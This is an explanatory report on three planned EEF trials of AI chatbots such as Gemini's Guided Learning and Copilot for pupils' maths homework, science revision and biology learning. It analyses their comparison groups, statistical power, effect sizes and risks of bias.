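The EEF announced three trials on 27 November 2026. In one, the Behavioural Insights Team plans a comparison with science pupils in England, similar to the Turkish maths trial, which compared a chatbot that gave answers, one that gave hints, and no chatbot. Verian's trial will cover maths homework. The trial by the University of Leeds and its partners will cover biology and whether pupils know when to use AI.

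The EEF wants up to 134 state-funded mainstream secondary schools across the three trials. Taking part is free, but schools need suitable computers and reliable internet, and they must help with the pupils' tests and surveys. So far, the EEF has described each trial in only a few sentences. The table lists these details and what each design could show.

| | Verian | Behavioural Insights Team | University of Leeds and partners |
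|---|---|---|---|
| **Pupils** | Year 9 (ages 13 to 14) | Year 10 (ages 14 to 15) | Year 9 (ages 13 to 14) |
| **Activity** | Maths homework | GCSE science revision | Learning biology |
| **AI tool** | Gemini's Guided Learning | Copilot or Gemini, in guided or standard mode | Not stated |
| **Comparison group** | Usual homework support | Revision without AI | Learning without AI |
| **Period of AI use** | Six weeks | One revision session | Not stated |
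| **Test** | In-class maths assessment, date not stated | Unaided assessment one to two weeks later | Test of learning and retention around three weeks later |
| **Schools sought** | Up to 51 | Up to 63 | Up to 20 |
| **What it could show** | Whether guided AI for homework beats what pupils have now | Whether AI helps revision, and whether the mode matters | Whether AI changes what pupils remember, and how well they judge when to use it |

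### Verian: Guided Learning for maths homework

Verian, a research company, plans to have Year 9 pupils use Guided Learning with their maths homework for six weeks, while a comparison group gets its usual support. In Sierra Leone, pupils used the same feature during lessons, in pairs, with a teacher in the room. Pupils doing homework mostly work alone, so Verian's trial will be closer to a test of the chatbot itself. But it will be harder to control, because pupils at home can easily switch to another chatbot.

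Homework is a sensible place to look for effects on disadvantaged pupils. According to the EEF's *Do homework clubs in secondary schools support maths attainment?*, time spent on homework seems to matter particularly in maths, and poorer pupils can have less access to support and a suitable place to study. Guided Learning might replace some of that support, but pupils who already have a laptop and a quiet room might benefit most. The EEF has not said how pupils without a computer at home would take part.

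The result will depend partly on what the comparison pupils normally do. Eedi once tested its own homework software with 2,901 Year 7 pupils at 20 UK schools. Eedi's *How to raise attainment in mathematics* reports that 89% of the comparison group used platforms such as Sparx or MathsWatch. If Verian's schools are similar, Guided Learning will have to outperform software made for maths homework, which is much harder than outperforming a worksheet.

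Many comparison pupils will probably use AI as well. In the EEF's trials with teachers, the comparison group in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* planned lessons without generative AI, while the comparison group in the Aila trial only had to avoid Aila and could use other AI tools, according to the EEF. The word "usual" suggests that Verian will likewise leave pupils' habits alone. Some comparison pupils might even have Guided Learning itself, since Google began adding it to Google Classroom worldwide in November, as Rojas reported.

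#### Guidance or just access to AI?

The EEF does not mention a group that would use Gemini in standard mode. Without one, Verian cannot separate the effect of guidance from the effect of having an AI tool.

If the Guided Learning group averaged 54% in the assessment and the comparison group 50%, the hints might have produced the extra four points. But pupils might have gained just as much from an ordinary chatbot that explained the maths, or they might have spent longer on homework because the software was new. A group using the chatbot in standard mode would help to distinguish these explanations. An average of 54% in that group would suggest that guidance added nothing, while 47% would suggest that the chatbot lowered scores without guidance and raised them with it.

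Finding no difference would be just as hard to explain, because Guided Learning might have no effect, or it might help pupils about as much as Sparx does.

A school deciding whether to set homework with Guided Learning needs to know whether the whole arrangement works better than its current one, and a comparison with usual support is the right way to find out. The missing group matters more to a parent whose child already uses ChatGPT and who wonders whether changing the setting would help.

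#### Whether pupils keep using it

The comparison also depends on pupils using Guided Learning. In the Aila trial, the EEF found that 81% of teachers with the tool used it at least once, and that use declined over the ten weeks. Use also fell in the ChatGPT trial. Those teachers were saving time, whereas pupils who switch from copying answers to working through hints will usually take longer. If many pupils stop after a fortnight, the trial will measure the effect of offering Guided Learning for homework, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it every week.

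It is easy to keep AI out of an assessment taken in class, but the EEF has not explicitly said that pupils will take this one unaided, and it has not given a date. If the test comes at the end of the six weeks and covers all the homework, it will measure some retention even without a separate delayed test, because pupils will have last practised some topics in the first week's homework, about five weeks earlier. They may, however, have gone over those topics in lessons since.

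### The Behavioural Insights Team: three ways to revise science

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a UK government unit, plans the most informative comparison. Year 10 pupils will revise science with a chatbot in guided mode, a chatbot in standard mode, or no AI. One to two weeks later, they will all take an unaided assessment.

Comparing standard mode with no AI shows the effect of revising with an ordinary chatbot. Comparing guided mode with standard mode shows what guidance adds, because both groups have AI. Comparing guided mode with no AI shows whether a chatbot set up for learning is worth using at all. A teacher needs all three comparisons, as the invented average scores below illustrate.

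| Pattern | No AI | Standard mode | Guided mode | What a teacher could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode does harm | 50% | 44% | 50% | Guided mode is safer than standard mode, but pupils revise equally well without AI |
| Any AI helps | 50% | 55% | 55% | AI is useful, and the setting makes no difference |
| Only guidance helps | 50% | 50% | 55% | AI is useful only when it guides |

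If standard mode does harm, a company could truthfully advertise that guided mode raises scores by six points compared with ordinary AI, even though pupils would have done just as well with their books. In the other two patterns, guided mode beats no AI by five points, so a trial comparing only guided mode with no AI would give the same result in both.

The Turkish trial found roughly the pattern in the top row. Waiting one or two weeks before the test would help show whether any harm lasts. If pupils using today's more accurate models still do worse in standard mode, the models' wrong answers will be a much less likely explanation.

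The result may differ for pupils revising for GCSE science because they should already know some of the material, whereas the Turkish students practised topics that a teacher had just gone over. The pupils might use a chatbot's explanation to fill a gap or correct a misunderstanding. But they might also read a summary, recognise most of it and stop without checking whether they could have recalled it themselves.

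#### What the pupils without AI do

The EEF has not described the revision activity for pupils without AI, and the choice of activity could change the result. If these pupils answer practice questions from memory, which is one of the best ways to revise, it will be hard for pupils using a chatbot to do better. If they reread their notes, pupils using a chatbot that asks questions could easily do better, but so could pupils given a sheet of questions on paper.

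The earlier experiment with Year 10 pupils in England, which compared a chatbot with note-taking, had this problem. The Behavioural Insights Team could reduce the problem by choosing an activity that pupils commonly use for revision and describing it in full.

#### Copilot or Gemini

The EEF says the trial will use "Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini". Schools will probably use the product they already have, though the EEF has not said so. The researchers could still compare modes fairly if they randomly assign the modes among the schools or pupils using each product. They could not reliably compare Copilot with Gemini, because schools that use Microsoft's software may differ in other ways from those that use Google's.

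Combining the products should make the findings apply more widely, as the EEF wanted. But the two guided modes may not be equivalent. Copilot's Study and Learn agent offers flashcards and quizzes, while Guided Learning relies more on questions and hints. If one works and the other doesn't, a combined average won't reflect the effect of either very well. The EEF has not named the Copilot feature that the trial would use.

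Each pupil apparently has only one revision session. This makes it easier to give the groups equal time and the same topic, but the trial can't show what happens as pupils get used to the tool. A pupil who finds guided questions interesting in the first session might be tired of them by the fifth.

### The University of Leeds: remembering biology and choosing when to use AI

The University of Leeds is working with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research, a charity that runs social surveys and evaluations. They will compare Year 9 pupils learning biology with and without AI tools. According to the EEF, they will test "learning and retention around three weeks later".

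It is unclear whether pupils will also take a test straight after learning. With both tests, the team could see whether AI changes how quickly pupils forget. Suppose pupils with AI average 70% at first and 50% after three weeks, while those without it average 62% and then 54%. AI would have put pupils ahead at first but behind later, the kind of reversal the EEF asked about in its tender. The delayed test alone would show only that pupils with AI scored four points lower.

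The EEF has not named the AI tools or said which mode pupils will use. If pupils use standard mode, the trial would repeat part of the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison, but with younger pupils and a longer delay. If they use guided mode, it would be closer to Verian's trial, but in a different subject and with less uncertainty about what the comparison group does. Either version would be useful, but a headline result for "AI" in biology would be hard to apply without knowing which mode pupils used.

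#### How to tell whether a pupil chose well

In the more original part of the study, the team will explore how well pupils judge when to offload a task to AI. The designs announced for the other two trials don't cover this. It is also closer to ordinary life, where pupils usually decide for themselves whether to open a chatbot.

It is also difficult to measure. Suppose Sam, the Year 9 pupil from the earlier examples, asks AI to explain how the lungs work but labels a diagram of the heart himself. To know whether he chose well, researchers would need to compare how much he remembered with how much he would have remembered if he had done the opposite, and they can't observe both for the same pupil and task.

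The team could let some pupils choose which tasks to give to AI, and pick the same number at random for others. If those who chose remembered more three weeks later, their judgement would have helped. The team could also ask pupils to predict how well they would do alone and then test them. This is simpler, but it measures only how well pupils know their own ability. A pupil might know exactly what she can do and still use AI to finish early.

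The researchers will also have to decide what counts as a good choice, because copying may look sensible when judged by homework marks but careless when judged by the later test.

The EEF has not said how the team will handle any of this. Its use of the word "explore" suggests that findings from this part of the study may be less certain than those from the comparison of pupils with and without AI. The earlier Year 10 experiment is not encouraging, because pupils misjudged which method helped them more.

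### Details that are still missing

The EEF usually gives much more information on a trial's project page. The Behavioural Insights Team is running another EEF trial in 2027, on whether short written guidance on Copilot helps college teachers plan lessons faster. According to the EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, researchers will randomly assign subject departments either to receive the guidance from the week of 1 February or to wait until the trial ends on 1 June. Teachers will keep weekly diaries until 21 May and can earn up to £75 in vouchers. Each college site will also get £100 if the teachers who have the guidance don't share it with others during the trial.

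Equivalent project pages for the three pupil trials do not appear to be online yet, nor do information sheets for schools or study plans. The announcement does not specify the number of pupils, the size of the grants, the reporting dates or whether the teams will randomly assign schools, classes or individual pupils.

In the EEF's trial of ChatGPT with teachers, researchers assigned whole schools, according to *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, an entry in the public trial register ISRCTN. If Verian does the same, each school will have either Guided Learning or its usual homework. The Behavioural Insights Team could instead assign pupils within a class, which would give all three groups the same teacher but make it harder to keep the groups separate.

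The number of schools in each trial is only weak evidence of whether it assigns whole schools, classes or pupils to groups. The Behavioural Insights Team's 63 schools would divide evenly into three groups of 21, one for each way of revising, but Verian's 51 schools would not divide evenly into two. The Leeds team would have only ten schools in each group if it assigned whole schools, so it seems more likely to assign classes or pupils.

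The number of pupils could vary just as much. Eedi's homework trial averaged about 145 pupils per school. At that rate, 51 schools would give Verian about 7,400 pupils, while one class of 25 from each school would give it about 1,300.

Schools may want some of these details before they sign up. The EEF says that eligibility and arrangements differ between the trials, and that schools must follow their usual safeguarding policies and meet some extra requirements, which it does not list. A head of maths, for example, would presumably want to know whether Guided Learning replaces the department's homework platform for six weeks or is used alongside it.

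### How far the designs match the tender

The three trials meet the tender's main conditions. All the pupils are aged 13 to 15, and all three trials use random assignment to estimate cause and effect. Copilot and Gemini are general-purpose tools, and two of the trials include the guided modes that the EEF had called promising. Schools will help with surveys, which could provide the required information on pupils' earlier use of AI.

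The EEF also promises to focus particularly on disadvantaged pupils. It has not said whether the teams will try to recruit schools with more of these pupils, or how they will compare the results of richer and poorer pupils. Verian's trial may be the most informative about disadvantaged pupils, because differences in support at home affect homework more than they affect a supervised revision session.

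#### Which thinking to protect

The EEF's broadest aim, according to its tender page, was to learn which thinking processes are "worth protecting" from AI and which AI could support. The announced designs address this only indirectly, because they compare one mode with another, or AI with no AI, and several things differ in each comparison. For example, a pupil in standard mode might ask the AI to recall facts, plan an answer and check it in one request.

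To find out which of these matters, a team could have some pupils recall the facts themselves and let AI organise them, while others get the facts from AI and organise them alone. Nothing in the announcement suggests that any team will do this, although the Leeds study of pupils' choices might come close.

Records of what pupils typed, which the EEF made optional, could also help. If most pupils in standard mode asked for summaries and then did badly, summarising would be an obvious possible cause. The records couldn't prove it, because pupils would have chosen for themselves what to ask.

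#### Longer-term effects and habits

The longest delay announced, about three weeks, may be enough to show whether pupils remember a lesson on the heart, but it is far too short to show whether using AI throughout Year 9 affects how well they cope with their GCSE courses.

The EEF had suggested testing for transfer between subjects and tracking pupils' use of generative AI after an experiment ended, but neither idea appears in the November descriptions. The EEF did say the trials would test what pupils can "apply" as well as what they understand and retain, so some tests may include unfamiliar problems.

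Habits are a separate problem from memory, since a pupil could remember this month's biology well and still become less willing to start an essay without help. Verian's six-week trial offers the best chance of seeing a habit begin, especially if the team records each week how often pupils open Guided Learning and what they ask for. To show that a habit had formed, researchers would have to check after the trial whether pupils still worked the same way without being asked.

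#### No English or history

All three announced trials are in maths or science. None is about writing, although in June the EEF gave planning essays as one example of what researchers might study, and its tender included drafting among the tasks that pupils might hand to AI.

Maths and science are easier to test because markers can usually agree on whether x = 10 or whether a pupil has explained the job of the heart, while two English teachers may give the same essay different marks. Short topics also fit into a revision session. These are good practical reasons for choosing maths and science, but the choice leaves out subjects where a chatbot can produce the whole piece of work and the writing itself is often what pupils are supposed to learn.

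The trials also leave out one of the more promising uses of AI. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, finds that the evidence of AI's impact on students' skills is most consistent where they use it for feedback and personalised instruction. Some studies of feedback report gains in aspects of literacy, though the effects vary considerably with pupils' age and subject. A trial could test this directly by having Year 9 pupils write a history essay, get comments from a chatbot and later write another essay without it. The EEF could choose only from the bids it received, and it has not said whether anyone proposed such a trial.

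## How large an effect the trials could detect, and what could mislead

Each of the three trials will compare groups' average scores, and part of any difference will be due to luck. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but in any one trial a group may still get a few more keen pupils or better teachers. Luck matters less in a larger trial, so researchers can detect smaller effects. A larger trial does not fix other problems, such as pupils in the comparison group using AI at home.

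### Effect sizes and months of progress

Researchers usually report a result as an effect size, measured in standard deviations, so that results from tests with different marking scales can be compared. Suppose pupils with AI average 54% and those without it average 50%. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the effect size is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20.

The EEF converts effect sizes into months of progress to help schools interpret them, according to Tes' *The EEF view*. Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, report a trial of Maths-Whizz, an online tutor that picks maths lessons and exercises to suit each child. The trial included 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 (ages 6 to 10) at 63 primary schools. Pupils offered the tutor scored 0.08 standard deviations higher in maths, which the EEF's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* translates into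 one extra month of progress. An effect of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 53% of it. For pupils eligible for free school meals, the effect was 0.14 standard deviations, or two months.

The months figure doesn't show how uncertain the result is. In the trial's plan, also called *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, Sahasranaman, Aston and colleagues put the minimum detectable effect at 0.11. This is the smallest true effect that the trial would have a good chance, usually set at 80%, of detecting. If the trial was about as precise as they planned, the 95% confidence interval around 0.08 would run from almost zero to 0.16. In the EEF's terms, Maths-Whizz might have added anywhere from zero to two months' progress.

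### Objections to counting in months

If an effect size of 0.08 equals one month's progress, a year's progress is roughly one standard deviation. That is about right for young children but too high for teenagers, whose scores rise less each year relative to the spread within their age group. The same effect size may therefore represent more extra learning time in Year 9 than in Year 2.

Other people use quite different scales. The blog post *It's time we changed*, which calls the conversion "seriously flawed", mentions that the education researcher John Hattie treats an effect of 0.4 as a year's learning. The EEF would count that as about five months. Accelerate counted the effect of 0.11 in the Goblins study as about three months, while the EEF would probably count it as one or two.

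The effect size also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a tool adds two marks to pupils' scores. If the standard deviation is 10 marks across a whole year group, the effect size is 0.20. In a top set, where pupils' scores are closer together, the standard deviation might be only 5 marks, and the same two marks would give an effect size of 0.40. Pupils in the top set would then appear to have made twice as much progress for the same amount of learning.

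The most serious problem for the AI trials is that converting results on a narrow test into months of progress can overstate how much pupils have learned. If Year 10 pupils revise one science topic with a chatbot in a single session and score 0.30 standard deviations higher on a test of that topic, the conversion would give them about four months of progress, far more than they could have learned in that session. The teams could avoid this by reporting the difference in marks, with its confidence interval, instead of months of progress.

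### How the EEF rates a result's security

Alongside the effect, the EEF normally publishes a security rating of up to five padlocks. A high rating means the result is trustworthy, whether or not the programme worked. Under the EEF's rules (2019), two peer reviewers score a trial on its design, its minimum detectable effect at the start and its dropout, and the lowest of the three scores counts.

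A trial needs random assignment, a minimum detectable effect of 0.20 or less and no more than 10% dropout to get five padlocks. Its rating falls to four if the minimum detectable effect is 0.21 to 0.29 or dropout is 11% to 20%, and to three if the minimum detectable effect is 0.30 to 0.39 or dropout is 21% to 30%. Reviewers can then remove up to two padlocks for other problems. In one of the EEF's worked examples, a trial falls from four to three because the comparison schools took up similar programmes.

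The EEF's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring* reports that the trial got four padlocks out of five. Its random assignment and planned precision would each have earned five, so it presumably lost one for dropout or another problem. The rating applies to the result for all pupils. The EEF calls the two-month figure for pupils on free school meals less secure because it comes from fewer pupils.

The tender tells research teams to follow the EEF's evaluation guidance "where relevant". The three AI trials may therefore not all get padlock ratings, but the minimum detectable effect will matter whether or not they do.

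### Why 25 pupils in one school count for less

Pupils in the same school share teachers, a timetable and often a neighbourhood. If a school has an excellent biology department, all 25 pupils in a class may score higher because of it. Testing another pupil in that class therefore adds less information than testing a pupil at a different school.

For a trial that assigns whole schools to two equal groups, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is roughly:

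**MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(4 × [ρ/J + (1 − ρ)/(J × n)])**

J is the total number of schools, n is the number of pupils tested in each, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

The two terms in the square brackets represent two sources of luck. The first, ρ/J, reflects which schools end up in each group, and it shrinks only with more schools. The second reflects differences between pupils in the same school, and it shrinks with more schools or more pupils per school.

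With 51 schools, the most that Verian is seeking, 25 pupils in each and a ρ of 0.15, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.34. Over 80% of the chance variation in the result comes from differences between schools, so testing 145 pupils in each school, nearly six times as many, would lower the figure only to 0.31. With this value of ρ, 25 pupils from one school provide about as much information as five pupils each from a different school, and even a very large school could not provide as much as seven such pupils.

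The table uses the same method for the numbers of schools the EEF hopes to recruit. The results are illustrations, not the trials' own calculations, and assume 25 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.15. The figures in brackets are the number of padlocks each trial would get for precision alone.

| Illustration | No baseline test | Baseline test explains half the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 51 schools, whole schools assigned | 0.34 (3) | 0.24 (4) |
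| 63 schools in three groups of 21, comparing two groups | 0.37 (3) | 0.26 (4) |
| 20 schools, whole schools assigned | 0.54 (1) | 0.38 (3) |
| 20 schools, pupils assigned within each | 0.23 (4) | 0.16 (5) |
| 63 schools, pupils assigned to three groups within each, comparing two groups | 0.16 (5) | 0.11 (5) |

With only 20 schools, the figures for whole-school assignment are slightly optimistic, because the multiplier should be nearer 3 than 2.8.

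#### What a baseline test adds

A baseline test, taken before the trial starts, lets researchers compare each pupil's final score with the score expected from the baseline. This removes much of the effect of chance differences between the groups. If the test explains half the variation in final scores, both between schools and within them, the minimum detectable effect falls by about 30%.

It is reasonable to assume that earlier test scores explain half the variation in pupils' later scores. Singh, Uwimpuhwe and colleagues found in *Improving Power Calculations in Educational Trials* (2023) that earlier national tests explained more than 62% of the variation between schools in GCSE English and more than 39% of the variation within them. The teams may not need to set a new baseline test, because pupils in England take national tests in English and maths at the end of primary school. Singh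 and colleagues found that using these results instead of a commercial test usually makes little difference to precision. The results should work well for Verian's maths trial but may predict biology or science scores less closely.

#### Differences between schools and between sets

The table's ρ of 0.15 is fairly cautious. Singh and colleagues put the typical share of variation between schools at 0.10 for GCSE maths and 0.13 for GCSE English, but did not study science. With a ρ of 0.10, Verian's trial of 51 schools could detect an effect of about 0.29, or 0.20 with the baseline test.

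But maths departments often group pupils by attainment. *Does the classroom level matter*, a report on the design of school trials, gives a figure of 74% for Year 11 maths. If one school supplied its top set and another its bottom set, the gap between schools would look much larger. At a ρ of 0.40, the minimum detectable effect for 51 schools would rise to about 0.51. A baseline test would reverse much of this increase, because schools usually choose sets by attainment. Verian could also include the whole year group from each school.

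#### Assigning pupils instead of schools

When pupils are randomly assigned within schools, every school has pupils in both groups, so the comparison doesn't depend on which schools end up in which group by chance. This is why a trial in 20 schools could detect an effect of about 0.23 without a baseline test, which is much smaller than the effect a trial in 51 schools could detect if it assigned whole schools.

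The EEF has assigned whole schools or classes in most of its 200-odd randomised trials. One reason, Moratti writes in *How to choose the right level of randomisation in trials*, is the risk of contamination, where comparison pupils get some of the treatment.

Some contamination may be worth accepting. With 20 schools and a baseline test, the minimum detectable effect is 0.38 if researchers assign whole schools and 0.16 if they assign individual pupils. Assigning pupils would therefore be more likely to detect a real effect unless contamination removed over half of the difference between the groups. Contamination would also make the measured effect too small, so the Leeds team would have to monitor how much sharing took place.

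### What size of effect to expect

Singh and colleagues say an effect of 0.10 is more common in EEF trials than one of 0.20. They calculate that a trial needs at least 230 schools, with 30 or more pupils in each, to detect an effect of 0.10 in GCSE maths, even when it uses earlier test results. The three AI trials hope to recruit only 134 schools between them. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2022) found similar effects on learning in randomised trials in poorer countries, with a median of 0.10 and larger, more variable effects in small studies.

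An effect of 0.10 would be a respectable result. The EEF named Maths-Whizz a "Promising Programme" after it had an effect of 0.08, and only about a tenth of the programmes the EEF evaluates earn that status.

If Guided Learning raises maths scores by 0.10, Verian would have roughly a one in five chance of a statistically significant result with 51 schools, whole-school assignment and a good baseline test. The measured effect would have to be at least 0.17 to be significant, well above the true effect, so a small trial that finds a small benefit tends to exaggerate it.

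Larger effects are also possible, because the AI trials are meant to test pupils on what they have just studied. The instructor-designed tools at 19 universities raised exam scores by about 0.3, and Guided Learning in Sierra Leone raised maths scores by 0.26. Verian's trial seems the most likely to miss a worthwhile effect, because its comparison pupils may already have good homework software. The Behavioural Insights Team's trial has the best chance of detecting even a fairly small effect if it assigns pupils within schools.

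### What could push a result the wrong way

#### Comparison pupils using AI at home

Some pupils in the comparison group will probably use AI at home for the topic being tested, so the researchers would underestimate AI's effect, whether good or bad. If this halved the difference between the groups, a trial would need four times as many schools to detect it.

The EEF says that, as a rough guide, reviewers treat this as a moderate risk when 20% of the comparison group does something similar to the treatment, and as a high risk at 50%. The best remedy is to have pupils study and take the test in supervised lessons, with little time between the two. The Leeds team can't keep that gap short if it wants to measure retention after three weeks. It can ask pupils in both groups what they used in the meantime, but it shouldn't simply drop those who used AI, because the remaining pupils would no longer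 be a random group.

Being in an experiment can also change how comparison pupils behave. Some may work harder to beat classmates who have a chatbot, which would make AI look worse than it is. Others may resent missing out and stop trying, which would make it look better. Promising these pupils that they will get the tool after the final test might reduce the resentment.

The EEF's two lesson-planning trials show how much a result depends on the comparison group. Year 7 and 8 science teachers with ChatGPT spent 69% as long planning lessons as a group the EEF had asked not to use generative AI. Primary teachers with Aila spent 76% as long as their comparison group, saving about 49 minutes a week, but that group could use other AI tools.

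Although the reported saving was larger for ChatGPT than for Aila, the percentages don't show which tool is better, because the trials involved different subjects and age groups. Comparison teachers' own use of AI could also hide some of Aila's effect. Suppose half of the Aila trial's comparison teachers used ChatGPT and spent 31% less time planning because of it. Their group's average would then be about 85% of the time needed without AI, and the Aila group's about 64%. On these invented figures, Aila would have saved about 36% of planning time, more than ChatGPT's 31%.

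The EEF's rating rules do not penalise a trial for comparison pupils' use of AI if both groups carry on with what they normally do, as they probably will in Verian's trial. The Behavioural Insights Team needs its comparison pupils to revise without AI, so any secret use would be more damaging in its trial.

#### Pupils who ignore the tool

EEF evaluators normally compare everyone in the group offered a tool with everyone in the group not offered it, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. The comparison includes pupils who never opened the tool, so it underestimates the effect of using the tool. But dropping those pupils would be worse, because it would usually leave the keener ones.

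In the Aila trial, 19% of the teachers who were offered the tool never used it. If those teachers saved no time, the average saving of 24% implies a saving of about 30% among those who tried it. Researchers can make this correction when the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. They have to define "use" before they see the results, or they could pick the definition that makes the tool look best.

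Eedi reports an effect of 0.17 for all pupils offered its homework software and 0.34 for those who used it as intended. The lower figure is more useful to a school deciding whether to buy the software, since some of its pupils won't use it as intended either. The higher figure is more useful for judging whether the software works when pupils do use it.

Pupils may also keep using a tool, but for less time than recommended. In the Maths-Whizz trial, pupils averaged 32 minutes a week rather than the recommended 45 to 60, and the EEF suggests that longer use might bring more benefit. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because the researchers did not randomly assign pupils to different amounts of time. Weekly records of how long pupils spend with Guided Learning would help Verian tell whether the tool is ineffective or pupils just aren't using it.

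#### Pupils who miss the final test

Dropout can push a result in either direction. Suppose AI has no effect and both groups would average 50%. If a tenth of the AI group, who would have averaged 30%, miss the test, the rest will average about 52%, compared with 50% in the other group. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that gap would appear as an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect for Maths-Whizz.

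Differences in exam attendance may have distorted the trial of Maths-for-Life, a programme for students aged 16 to 18 who were retaking GCSE maths. The EEF reported in February 2026 that students on the programme made two months' less progress than others, but gave the finding a low security rating. Students on the programme were more likely to turn up for the exam. If the extra students who sat it were weaker than the rest, they could have lowered the group's average and made the programme look harmful.

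The remedy is to lose as few pupils as possible, which schools can help with by holding catch-up tests for those who are absent. Researchers can also compare the baseline scores of missing pupils in each group, and check whether the result holds under different assumptions about how those pupils would have scored. None of this fully replaces the lost scores, because the missing pupils may be less motivated in ways that no earlier test recorded.

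#### Tests too close to the task

A test that resembles what the AI group has practised will exaggerate the benefit. If a guided chatbot quizzes pupils on the heart and the final test uses nearly the same questions, pupils who revised from a textbook might score lower even if they understand the heart equally well.

The EEF asked for tests close to what pupils were learning, but a team can still have someone who has not seen the AI sessions write a test on the same topic. The test could include unfamiliar problems, and markers could score it without knowing which group each pupil was in. For Maths-Whizz, the evaluators used Star Maths, a general test from another company. A gain of 0.08 on that test is more convincing than a larger gain on Maths-Whizz's own exercises would have been.

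A test can also hide a real effect if it is so easy that most pupils get nearly full marks, because those taught by the better method can't score much higher than the rest. Trying the questions out first with similar pupils would show whether the test is too easy.

#### Small groups of disadvantaged pupils

If a quarter of pupils are disadvantaged, a class of 25 has about six. With 51 schools, each assigned as a whole, the minimum detectable effect for these pupils alone would be about 0.42, or 0.30 after adjusting for the baseline test. With 20 schools, it would be 0.68, or 0.48 with the adjustment. A trial could easily miss a real harm or show a large benefit that is mostly luck.

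Testing more pupils in each school helps a good deal here. With 145 pupils per school, about 36 would be disadvantaged, and the smallest effect that a trial in 51 schools with a baseline test could detect would fall from 0.30 to 0.23. Teams could also recruit schools in poorer areas. But Singh and colleagues think it practically infeasible to design a trial that could detect an effect of 0.10 among pupils on free school meals.

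Researchers can show that AI helps disadvantaged pupils more than others only by testing the difference between the two effects directly. In the Maths-Whizz trial, the effect for poorer pupils was two months against one, but the gap between 0.14 and 0.08 is smaller than the likely uncertainty in either figure. Aston and colleagues interpret the gap as a bigger benefit for those on free school meals, which may be right but needs another trial to confirm it.

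Testing many subgroups also creates false findings. If AI makes no difference to anyone and a team runs ten separate tests, the team has about a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result. The teams can limit this risk by naming a few comparisons in their published study plans, starting with disadvantaged pupils.

#### Models that change before publication

Google and Microsoft could update Gemini or Copilot during the trials or before the results come out. Google did this in Sierra Leone, where pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six weeks and then Gemini 3.0 Pro. An update during a trial makes the result an average over two versions, though the comparison is still fair because of random assignment.

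It is hard to predict whether a result from an older model will understate or overstate the benefit of a newer one. The newer model might explain maths better, which would make the old result too pessimistic, but it might also give pupils the answer more readily when they ask. Researchers can record which model pupils used and on what dates, save examples of its replies, and publish quickly. They could also repeat a small part of the experiment with the newer model. A finding about how pupils learn, for example that they remember more after attempting a question first, should last longer than a finding about one version of Copilot.

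### If a trial finds no difference

If Verian measured an effect of 0.02 with 51 schools and a good baseline test, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.15 to 0.19 on the table's assumptions. On the EEF's scale, pupils with Guided Learning could be anywhere from about two months behind the others to about two months ahead. A trial of this size could not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a worrying harm, so a headline saying that AI makes no difference to learning would be wrong.

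Kraft (2020) points out that statistical significance depends on sample size and does not show whether an effect is large enough to matter. A trivial effect could be statistically significant in a trial with thousands of schools, while a small trial could miss an important effect.

A null result would mean different things depending on how pupils used the tool. If most pupils worked through Guided Learning every week and did no better, that would be evidence that its hints add little to the homework support schools already have. If most gave up early, the guidance might still work for pupils who kept using it, perhaps in supervised homework clubs. An average effect of zero could also result from gains for some pupils and losses for others.

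A trial's result can also depend on how long it runs. In its 20-school homework trial, Eedi found no clear difference at six months, but an effect of 0.17 at twelve months, 0.46 at eighteen and around 0.3 at twenty-four. With so few schools, some of that variation may be due to chance, but a report after six months would have missed the benefit.

Researchers would need a very narrow confidence interval to conclude that AI makes almost no difference. If they assigned whole schools, with 25 pupils per school and a baseline test, they would need more than 500 schools to estimate an effect to within 0.05 either way. The Behavioural Insights Team could narrow its margin to about 0.08, or one month on the EEF's scale, by assigning pupils within its 63 schools. A result near zero with that margin would be good evidence that a single session with an ordinary chatbot does not seriously harm what pupils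 remember a week or two later.

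## What schools and government could do with the results

The EEF hopes the trials will help schools decide when and how pupils should use AI, and help technology companies design tools that support learning. The trials will partly test choices that Google and the government have already made. Google is making guided mode the default in its classroom software, and the Department for Education expects AI products for schools to give hints before answers.

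### From a trial report to a lesson

Schools will first see the results in a published evaluation, like the one for the EEF's recent Aila trial. An outside organisation, the National Foundation for Educational Research, ran that evaluation, and the EEF gave the findings a high security rating. The EEF announced the saving in planning time, but also reported that fewer than one in five teachers thought the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching.

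Few teachers will read a full evaluation. Most are more likely to see the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF)'s Teaching and Learning Toolkit, which summarises the evidence on 30 approaches, or one of its guidance reports. The EEF published its current guidance on digital technology in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A single new trial will barely change a Toolkit average that already draws on many studies.

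Advice specific to AI will probably appear in a new interactive tool for teachers, funded by Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. The EEF plans to promote the tool through 32 schools in England that it funds to share research, and through partners in 20 countries. There is plenty of demand for such advice. By the EEF's figures, 49% of teachers use AI at least monthly, but fewer than one in ten schools worldwide have given staff a formal framework for it.

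Changes to software can spread much faster than guidance. A company can change a default setting for every school account at once, while a guidance report depends on thousands of departments reading and acting on it. But companies choose which findings to act on, and they may be slower to act on one that would make their product less popular with pupils.

### Decisions the trials could inform

A head of maths could use Verian's trial to decide whether to set homework with Guided Learning. Science teachers could use the Behavioural Insights Team's trial when they advise pupils on GCSE revision. Whoever manages a school's AI accounts could also use it to choose between guided and standard mode. If the University of Leeds team finds that pupils are poor judges of when to use AI, teachers would have a reason to set simple rules, such as attempting a question before asking AI about it.

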